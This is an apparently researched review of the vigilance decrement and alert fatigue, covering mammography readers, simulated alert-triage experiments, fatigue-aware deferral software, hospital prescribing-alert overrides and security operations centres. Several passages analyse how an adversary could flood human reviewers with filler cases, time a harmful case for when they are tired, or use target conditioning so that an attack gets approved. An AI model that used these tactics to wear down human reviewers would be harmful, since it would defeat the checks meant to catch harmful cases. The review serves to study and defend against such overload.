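During the Second World War, radar operators became worse at detecting aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and look out for the occasional double jump. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement.

The usual definition of the vigilance decrement does not separate a reduced ability to detect targets from a greater reluctance to report them. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes the decrement as a fall in sensitivity (in the medical sense, the hit rate) or a rise in specificity (the share of harmless cases that people correctly pass). Someone who only became more reluctant to report anything would show both changes.

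The largest study of professionals at work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found mainly such a change of criterion. In it, 360 specialists read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not measurably change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The readers became more reluctant to recall women, but almost all the recalls they no longer made would have been false alarms.

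That result depended on the readers' starting criterion. In an earlier study of 148 radiologists in Norway, the criterion shifted similarly over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected also fell, by about 5%. Readers in both countries started out recalling many healthy women to avoid missing a cancer. A reviewer who was already reluctant to stop cases would have fewer false alarms to give up, and the same shift would make them miss more cases that should be stopped.

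In England, breaks partly reversed the fall in recall rates. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes. Rest can therefore undo some of the reluctance that builds up during a session, but it can't change how rare harm is.

The English readers also chose their own pace and breaks, and a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with classic vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon disappears. A flood could take away much of reviewers' control over their pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that found little sign of a decline over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but found a decline when they arrived quickly.

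### Experiments with security alerts

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) uses a simulated alert queue to study how false alerts affect security analysts. Each of the 73 alerts concerns a user who apparently logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. Thirty are real signs of trouble. The other 43 have innocent explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country while its owner is abroad. A playbook gives travel times and advice on how to judge each alert.

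In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 people at a university, mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant judged 50 alerts and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. Half of the alerts were false for 25 people, and 86% were false for the other 26. (The title calls this share the false alarm rate, as some other security papers do.) Nobody was told how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

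| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts passed on, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alerts passed on, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of the alerts passed on, median | 80% | 33% |
| Correct verdicts, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in hit rates was not statistically significant. But the people who saw mostly false alerts had only seven real ones to find, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in hit rate.

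Most of the drop in precision comes from the higher share of false alerts, although Layman and Roden present it as a loss of analyst performance. Judging by the averages, analysts escalated about 28% of the false alerts when half of all alerts were false, and 23% when 86% were. An analyst who escalated 78% of real alerts and 28% of false ones in both conditions would have had a precision of 74% in the first and 31% in the second. Senior analysts do waste time as a result, but because the detector produces more false alerts.

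The same averages give a d′ of about 1.4 when half of the alerts were false and 1.2 when 86% were. The criterion rose by only about 0.2, but it should have risen by about 1.4 if misses and false alarms were equally bad. The small rise fits the research on feedback, since participants received none. It also fits one participant's comment about passing on more alerts than seemed necessary so that no threat would go unnoticed.

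The clearest effect was that people took 37% longer per alert when most alerts were false, perhaps because they saw too few real ones to learn what to look for, or because false alerts take longer to rule out. In the previous section's example, the same slowdown would cut a reviewer's capacity from 60 cases an hour to 44, which is below the normal load of 50, so a backlog would grow even without counting the filler. The reviewers might not notice the strain, as the two groups gave similar ratings of their workload and the same average confidence in their answers.

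The sessions lasted less than an hour, whereas a working analyst may face hundreds or thousands of false alerts. The details also varied from alert to alert, which gave participants little chance to become habituated. Older experiments on distrust come closer to reproducing habituation. Operators who learn that an alarm system is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tend to respond to about that percentage of its alarms. If they have no good way to check alarms, they tend to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

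*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of irrelevant alerts on a harder task. The 124 master's students, mostly working in pairs, had 50 minutes with the alert system of a real university security centre, running on recorded traffic into which the researchers had inserted two attacks. Some students used the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules. Those rules reported things the university allowed, such as chat software, and neither attack triggered them, so both groups had the same evidence of the attacks.

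With the default rules, 57% of pairs reported at least one of the attacks, compared with 71% of pairs with fewer rules. The difference came mainly from the attack that caused just one high-priority alert. Pairs with fewer rules had about three times the odds of finding it. The other attack caused several high-priority alerts, and the difference in how often pairs found it was small enough to be chance. Irrelevant alerts may therefore do the most harm when an attack causes only one high-priority alert.

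The experiment can't show which process was responsible, because students with more alerts had less time for each and may also have started to expect alerts to be irrelevant. They knew there would be at least one attack and could earn half a bonus point towards their final exam for identifying an attacker, so they had more reason to stay suspicious than an analyst on an ordinary day. Rosso and colleagues designed the study to test a method of measuring security centres, and they acknowledge that students lack analysts' training and experience.

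### Software that allows for a tiring reviewer

In a method called learning to defer, software learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a person. Most versions assume that the person is always equally reliable. FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, keeps count of how many cases the person has already handled. It assumes that accuracy first rises, as the person warms up, and then falls. Write n for the number of cases handled, m for the number at which accuracy peaks and h for the midpoint of the decline. Accuracy is then:

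**start + (peak − start) × (n / m)², up to case m**

**floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − h))), after case m**

The constant k sets how steep the decline is. One example curve starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines toward a floor of 50%, with a k of 0.09. In a session of 200 cases, it would peak after 5 cases and reach its midpoint at 100.

| Cases handled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
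| 5 | 95% |
| 75 | 91% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 125 | 54% |
| 150 | 51% |

In simulations with four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than systems that ignored fatigue. Its advantage on one set was about 4 percentage points over the best alternative when the simulated person tired quickly, and about 2.5 points when they stayed reliable. (These figures average over different divisions of work between the person and the software.)

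No people took part, and the curve is an assumption, as is the one in Turan's simulation. Zhang and colleagues describe one test as a real-world human study, but it used a simulated expert. They based the expert's decline on a 1997 mammography experiment, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That decline is much gentler than the example curve, and the English readers' detection rate did not fall at all over 200 cases. FALCON also treats every kind of error as equally likely, so it cannot represent a reviewer who becomes more willing to approve harmful cases and less likely to stop harmless ones.

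Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, started from the records of 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of them became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves, and 9 of those had passed the attention checks. Large declines were therefore rare on this short, easy task. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short time, then recovered completely.

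Mou and colleagues built software that learns how a person's accuracy changes during a session and tracks whether their recent answers were right. They tested it on simulated experts modeled on three of these workers. It raised the combined accuracy of person and software by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with software that ignored changes over time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers. In a second test, on chest X-rays, they exaggerated a pattern of decline taken from a study of tired radiologists, so those results are a stress test of the software and provide little evidence about real radiologists.

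Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern in advance. When the researchers withheld whether the person's recent answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Recent answers mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but they added no more than about 0.6 points for the worker with the sharpest decline. A flood would cause this kind of drop, so such software may be least useful when an adversary is overloading the reviewer.

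### When the harmful case arrives

In all of these studies, harmful cases arrived in random order or at times unrelated to the reviewer's condition. An adversary can instead wait until the reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful case. On the example curve above, average accuracy over 200 cases is about 72%, so a harmful case that arrived at random would have about a 28% chance of getting a wrong verdict. If an adversary sent 150 filler cases first, that chance would rise to about 49%.

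The closest thing to a test of this is an older experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden describe. People practised on simulated security alerts, of which either 52% or 12% were real, and then everyone judged a new set in which 32% were real. The 12% group caught fewer of the real alerts and raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity was lower, so a shift in criterion cannot explain the result, and the difference remained after real alerts had become more common. If filler has the same effect on working analysts, an adversary could stop the flood, let the queue return to normal and still face a reviewer who is worse at telling real alerts from false ones.

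## What hospital alerts show

Most of the experiments in the previous section lasted an hour or two. Hospitals can supply evidence from years of ordinary work, because their prescribing software records each alert and how the clinician responded. These records cover millions of decisions but rarely show which decisions were right.

### From alert to override

When a clinician orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record. It may raise an alert if the drug could interact with another one, the dose looks wrong or the patient has a recorded allergy. Passive alerts appear on the screen without requiring a response, while others interrupt the clinician, who must respond before continuing.

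At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, an allergy alert halts the order until the prescriber accepts the alert or overrides it with a reason from a list. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of these alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

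Override rates are also high for alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

An override lets the order go ahead, so it counts as an approval in the first section's equation. But the prescriber may still have taken the alert into account. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons prescribers give, and monitoring can be sensible when a drug is risky but necessary. The heart-rhythm warnings in Geneva, for example, led to monitoring but rarely to a change of treatment.

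Alerts can still be useful when override rates are high. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Interaction alerts improved it in only 5 of the 10 studies that measured their effect separately. Most of the 69 studies had weak designs, and few measured whether patients were healthier.

### How many overrides are right

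Many of the alerts in Birmingham gave the prescriber little reason to change the order. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

Researchers usually judge overrides by having pharmacists or physicians compare a sample with the patients' records and with guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected the results of 23 studies:

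| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The share of interaction alert overrides judged appropriate varies so widely that an average would mean little. In two studies of intensive care units that overlapped in time, judges rated 0% and 82% of these overrides appropriate. Judges within the same study generally agreed with each other, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the difference. The studies probably differed in which alerts the software showed and in what the judges counted as a good reason for an override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the share of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

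Clinicians who override most alerts can have good reasons for most of their overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) studied primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. They sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

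It is much less clear how often inappropriate overrides hurt patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. In Poly and colleagues' review, five of 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

### Why override rates do not measure fatigue

Suppose 100 alerts include 10 for dangerous orders that the prescriber should change. A careful prescriber changes those 10 orders and overrides the other 90 alerts. A prescriber who accepts 10 alerts at random has the same 90% override rate but changes, on average, only one of the dangerous orders.

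A low rate of inappropriate overrides doesn't show that prescribers stop most dangerous orders. The prescriber who accepts alerts at random makes 90 overrides, and only 9 of them, or 10%, are inappropriate. To find the share of dangerous orders that prescribers stop, researchers also need to know how many of the accepted alerts were genuine.

Slight and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit on the share of genuine warnings that clinicians heeded. Clinicians accepted 40% of all interaction alerts and overrode the other 60%. If 31.8% of the overrides were inappropriate, as in the sample, then overridden genuine warnings made up about 19% of all alerts. Even if every accepted alert was genuine, clinicians heeded only 40 of every 59 genuine warnings, or 68%. The true figure could be higher, because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most alerts.

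Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a better measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated a test for whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that comparing override rates across types of alert can help identify fatigue. Clinicians who have stopped paying attention should override every type at about the same rate, regardless of importance. If the rates differ, clinicians are still distinguishing between alerts, although they may misjudge some types or find them badly designed. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The clinicians may have underestimated those alerts in particular.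 If so, making the danger clearer could help more than showing fewer alerts.

The Birmingham data show that this comparison is hard to interpret. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.8% of alerts for drugs the patient had no record of receiving, and almost the same share for drugs the patient had already received. This looks like the inattention that Ray and colleagues describe. Physicians at the hospital also told the researchers informally that they often expect an alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

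But similar rates could also mean that nearly all the allergy alerts were equally irrelevant. Prescribers at the hospital overrode 81.3% of interruptive alerts overall, so they did not dismiss everything. They may have formed a habit of dismissing allergy alerts in particular, and that habit may usually have led to the right decision. Masud and colleagues consider both explanations and cannot tell which is correct.

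It is also unclear how similar the rates would have to be. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. For the six drug combinations that caused the most alerts, override rates ranged from 80.6% to 92.4%. The highest acceptance rate was therefore more than two and a half times the lowest (19.4% compared with 7.6%), even though the override rates look similar.

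Clinicians may also dismiss an alert because it appears at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. The reminder could appear before the pharmacists had finished their part of the check. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described dismissing an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some participants said they felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they did not rely on them at all.

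Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. This definition would avoid treating every override as a failure. However, it requires someone to judge responses repeatedly over a long period, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure.

### Volume, repetition and relevance

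A hospital with more alerts usually also has more repeated and irrelevant ones, so it is hard to tell whether the number, repetition or irrelevance of alerts affects clinicians. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these factors by analysing three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

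Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders, so the reminders are better evidence about load. The table shows how acceptance of reminders varied between clinicians after adjusting for the other factors.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
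| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | No significant difference |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

These are relative differences, so a 30% reduction would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year.

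Clinicians' acceptance of reminders depended on how many appeared during a visit, but the number of visits in a year made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that reminders on the same screen compete for attention, and suggests that clinicians did not simply wear out from seeing more patients.

The acceptance rate could fall by nearly as much even if clinicians judged reminders as well as before. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only one, an increase to 4.2 reminders would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). Limited time alone could therefore explain the result, although clinicians would still leave more reminders unanswered.

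Ignoring reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more of them, including more repeats, because an ignored reminder about an overdue test may return at the next visit. A simple theory of overload also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts had higher acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took. Similar differences could have affected the other results.

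The researchers also tested whether clinicians respond less to the same reminder as the months pass. Only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because by late in the season more patients had received the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out the effect. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

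The association between repetition and overrides was clearer when alerts repeated for the same patient. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode 58.4%. For reminders, the figures were 87.9% and 51.9%. Much of this may be sensible consistency, since a good reason to override an alert may still apply when the alert repeats.

Ancker and colleagues describe a small study of the blood thinner warfarin that gives better evidence on alert volume. Experts reviewed patients' charts to decide which overrides of interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This result is closer than an override rate to what an adversary would want to cause, because it concerns mistakes.

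A randomised trial of public health messages also isolated the effect of volume, though it measured memory instead of decisions. Each additional message a week reduced by 41% the odds that clinicians could recall a message's content. But one review of override studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Hospitals differ in so many other ways that comparing them could easily hide an effect.

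Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without changing anyone's behaviour. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant interaction alerts. Removing 50 of every 100 alerts, all of which pharmacists would have overridden, would be enough to produce this fall, because they would still accept 7 alerts, but out of 50 instead of 100.

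A stronger test measures what clinicians prescribe. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. When the software showed alerts only for high-risk interactions, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. This is good evidence that low-value alerts can interfere with important ones. It does not show whether the improvement came from more relevant alerts or from fewer alerts, because removing the low-value ones changed both.

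Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed prescribers at a Japanese university hospital for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*. Of the 150 who answered, 55% admitted that they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them, which is rubber-stamping. However, only a quarter of the hospital's physicians and dentists responded, and those annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to do so.

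The hospital then removed two types of low-value alert, which had appeared about 13,000 times a month. One warned about prescriptions with seven or more drugs, and the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point after it was removed. The alert may therefore have had a small effect even though doctors disliked it. The study did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

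### Alarms at the bedside

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit. A nurse can silence the alarm without looking into the cause, so a count of silenced alarms would not show how well nurses respond. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* instead classified intensive care nurses' responses as effective or ineffective. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and either dealt with the cause or informed a doctor. Silencing, delaying or ignoring an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective.

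By that standard, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the hospital introduced an alarm-management manual and 46.9% afterwards. These figures are more informative than an override rate, because a nurse who checks a false alarm and finds nothing wrong has still examined the case. They do not show what share of real emergencies nurses missed, or whether the number of alarms caused the poor responses.

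*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent alerts with low specificity to slower or weaker responses. Staff sometimes turned alarms off because they had found the volume unsustainable. Those alarms can stay off after the surge has ended, like the permanent exceptions that security staff add after false alarms.

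### From accidental overload to a deliberate flood

Hospital override rates are not an estimate of how often an overloaded reviewer would approve an attack, because prescribers review orders they have just written, usually for patients they know something about. They may have considered the risk before the alert appeared. A fraud analyst or security officer usually sees a case that someone else created, and has less reason to assume it is legitimate.

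Hospitals also have no adversary choosing when an alert appears or what it resembles. If a hospital finds that clinicians correctly override one type of alert nearly every time, it can turn that alert off because it can expect future orders to resemble past ones. An organisation facing an adversary cannot rely on past cases in this way, because once an alert is gone, the adversary can choose a harmful case that only that alert would have caught.

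The competition between simultaneous alerts is more likely to carry over. If Ancker and colleagues' result were causal and applied to filler, each filler alert added to a screen would multiply the acceptance rate by 0.7, so three would reduce it by about two-thirds. This extrapolates considerably from differences between clinicians in primary care, but the warfarin study had a similar result, linking extra alerts to inappropriate overrides.

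An adversary could also exploit reviewers' tendency to repeat their earlier decisions. In a hospital, this tendency is often reasonable because a repeated alert usually concerns the same patient and the same drug. But an adversary could use target conditioning, which means submitting harmless cases first so that reviewers are more likely to approve a harmful one later.

An attacker gains little by flooding reviewers who already approve nearly everything. In Birmingham, prescribers accepted only 1.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. If extra alerts halved that figure, the override rate would rise from 98.5% to about 99.3%. Flooding could do much more damage where reviewers still stop most harmful cases.

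## What security operations centres show

In a security operations centre, a team watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Unlike hospital prescribers, these reviewers face adversaries, so evidence from these centres is closer to the case of a deliberate flood. There is much less of it, because organisations rarely publish their alerts or the details of break-ins.

### What a first-line analyst does

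Antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detectors raise alerts. A central system gathers them, along with activity records from servers and other machines, and applies rules to find suspicious combinations, such as alerts from several tools about one server. A first-line analyst decides which results need investigation and passes those to a second-line analyst. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe a third line of analysts, who do forensic work and hunt for threats.

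In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. The interviewees said judging an alert depends heavily on knowing the organisation. One team investigated a large flow of data to an outside company before learning that its customer had recently bought that company. Another team saw a surge of unusual network traffic, which turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

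Some centres monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. Their analysts usually report threats and leave the response to the customer. Interviewees said these analysts tend to report anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine. A cautious first reviewer therefore leaves more work for the next one.

### How many alerts arrive

The best measurements come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. They analysed 115.6 million alerts that its network monitor produced between 2018 and 2022. About 135,000 alerts arrived each day until August 2020. From December 2020, after the centre had improved its rules and begun to block some traffic automatically, the average was about 25,000 a day.

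Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which left almost 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Nine people each working eight hours at 12 alerts an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed, would examine 864 a day, or about 6%. The true load was heavier, because the count excludes alerts from the centre's other tools, which the researchers could not access.

This facility's network is also not typical, because researchers can connect to it from anywhere in the world, so it may attract more scanning than a closed company network. But a company network can also produce many alerts from a few rules. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from six rules in one tool.

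The number of alerts also depends on how software groups events. The Illinois monitor combined many scans from the same source into one alert. When Yang and colleagues counted every scanned machine separately, the total rose from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million. Grouping saves analysts work, but the combined alert does not list the machines that the attacker scanned.

### Three meanings of "false positive"

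Analysts use "false positive" for at least three kinds of alert:

1. A wrong match, where the rule mistakes one thing for another. One retailer sold a folding table whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. Every sale set off an alert.
2. A correct match on legitimate activity, which Alahmadi and colleagues call a benign trigger. A rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java, for example, on a machine that the organisation has decided not to update.
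3. A failed attack, where the alert is right about the attacker's intention but no damage follows.

Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

These alerts have a precision of 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harmful, and at least 27% if failed attacks also count. Even the 0.01% figure rests on only three attacks in 19 months, which caused 1,114 alerts, 1,101 of them from a single attack.

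The shares for failed attacks and benign triggers are minimums, since the researchers counted only clear cases. They also used "benign trigger" broadly, and more than a third of the alerts in that group reported failures in the centre's own logging, which is useful to know but not a sign of an attack. Outside firms that the centre had hired to test its security caused another 2.7 million alerts, nearly a fifth of the period's total. Most of those came in early 2022, when the firms were checking for Log4j, a newly discovered software flaw.

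These distinctions help explain a disagreement in the literature. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked in security centres and found that false positives did not greatly concern them. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that most alerts that people call false positives are benign triggers, which analysts do not blame on the tool.

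The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that were false. Another practitioner said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and a third said 50 in 200. These estimates can't be compared unless each person says which kinds of alert they counted.

A better rule can also prevent a wrong match, whereas preventing a benign trigger requires information that the rule lacks, such as which machines the organisation has agreed not to update. Analysts often deal with benign triggers by adding exceptions to the rule, and these tend to accumulate. The retailer's analysts could not switch off their rule, because it might also catch a real attack on the database.

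A detection rule can distinguish failed attacks from successful ones only if it has evidence of whether the attack worked. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that analysts do significantly more unnecessary work when rules don't make this distinction or don't limit repeated alerts. At one centre, better rule design reduced the workload without reducing coverage.

### Research on causes and remedies

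Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed the field in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the review groups remedies by whether the software acts alone, assists the analyst or collaborates with the analyst. Ndichu and colleagues compared it with six other recent surveys and found that none of the seven covered whether the remedies withstand an adversary. This gap is serious because a filter that works on accidental noise may fail when an attacker designs the noise to get through it.

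Ndichu and colleagues also found that few of the 87 studies at the core of their own survey tested a method in real operations. They define alert fatigue by three measures: the rate of false positives, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They cite analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports as evidence for the fall in accuracy.

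*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) is one of the few studies of staff judging their own centre's alerts. Twelve employees decided whether real alerts showed a security problem, and 83% of their decisions were correct, but they were much less successful at justifying them. The study does not show how accurate the same people would be with thousands of alerts waiting.

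Of the remedies, risk-based alerting is most like the scoring systems in the first section. It adds up evidence about each user or machine and triggers a review only when the total passes a threshold, instead of sending every alert to an analyst. Uetz and colleagues tested a version that ranks individual alerts. An alert scores higher if its rule is rated severe, if many alerts, or alerts from many different rules, concern the same machine within a short time, if that type of alert is rare, or if it does not recur at regular intervals.

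Across eight datasets, this method gave a real alert a higher score than a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone and 50% for guessing. Most of the datasets came from simulated networks, and the researchers assumed that every alert takes the same time to review. Analysts could reach real alerts sooner with this method, but the result doesn't show that they would judge them better. Automated triage could reduce the load further, though most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks.

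Many of the best-known statistics on overload come from surveys by security companies, which are weak evidence. Williams (2025), in *SOC analysts face alert overload, duplicate effort, survey finds*, reports on a survey of 200 security professionals conducted by Devo, which sells software for handling alerts. In the survey, 84% of organisations said their analysts unknowingly investigated the same incidents several times a month. It is unclear how respondents could count duplicates that the analysts had not noticed.

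Erbacher quotes a survey by another security company, FireEye, in which 52% of alerts were false. FireEye surveyed senior executives at large companies, who are unlikely to review alerts themselves. Vectra AI, which also sells threat detection, cites a figure of 46% in *Alert fatigue explained*, taken from a report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia. Chuvakin collected many such statistics in *Anton’s Alert Fatigue* and called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless".

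### Did overload cause missed attacks?

If overload causes analysts to miss attacks, there should be break-ins where an alert appeared, nobody acted on it, and the number of other alerts was the reason. Yang and colleagues' data allow a partial check. They matched 11 successful attacks with the alerts from the same day. The network monitor revealed seven of the attacks, and the relevant alerts survive for five of those:

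| Attack | Related alerts | All alerts that day | Related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account used for scanning | 22 | 163,878 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Unknown software flaw, then scanning | 18 | 124,154 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Open port used to attack others | 12 | 17,946 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Database break-in | 1,101 | 17,839 | 1 in 16 |
| Cryptocurrency mining by an insider | 1 | 24,921 | 1 in 24,900 |

Analysts found the insider from a single alert among nearly 25,000. The centre had written a rule for cryptocurrency mining after the monitor missed an earlier case. A rule this specific may have made the alert easier to notice.

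The other four attacks caused no relevant alerts, so they can't have been missed because analysts were overloaded. In one case, the attacker used a stolen account to send a few phishing emails, which looked like ordinary traffic. Account owners noticed two of the four attacks, and other people or tools found the rest.

The list is biased, however, because it includes only attacks that someone eventually discovered. If analysts dismissed the alerts from a break-in that nobody later discovered, those alerts would be among the 24% with no known cause.

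Overload is hard to identify even with a detailed record, as the database break-in shows. In November 2021, an attacker entered a server at 3:42 a.m. through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11 a.m., almost three and a half hours after that alert. By then the server had caused 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in four hours.

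The number of other alerts could have caused the delay, but so could having fewer analysts on duty at night. Across the centre's longer record of attacks, most discoveries came during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. Yang and colleagues do not report how many analysts were working that night or what they were doing, so the delay is not clear evidence of overload.

The same attacker had also scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, causing five alerts that in hindsight were warnings. But the monitor recorded failed attacks from more than 700,000 addresses in 19 months. Analysts could not have investigated them all, so ignoring those five alerts may have been reasonable at the time.

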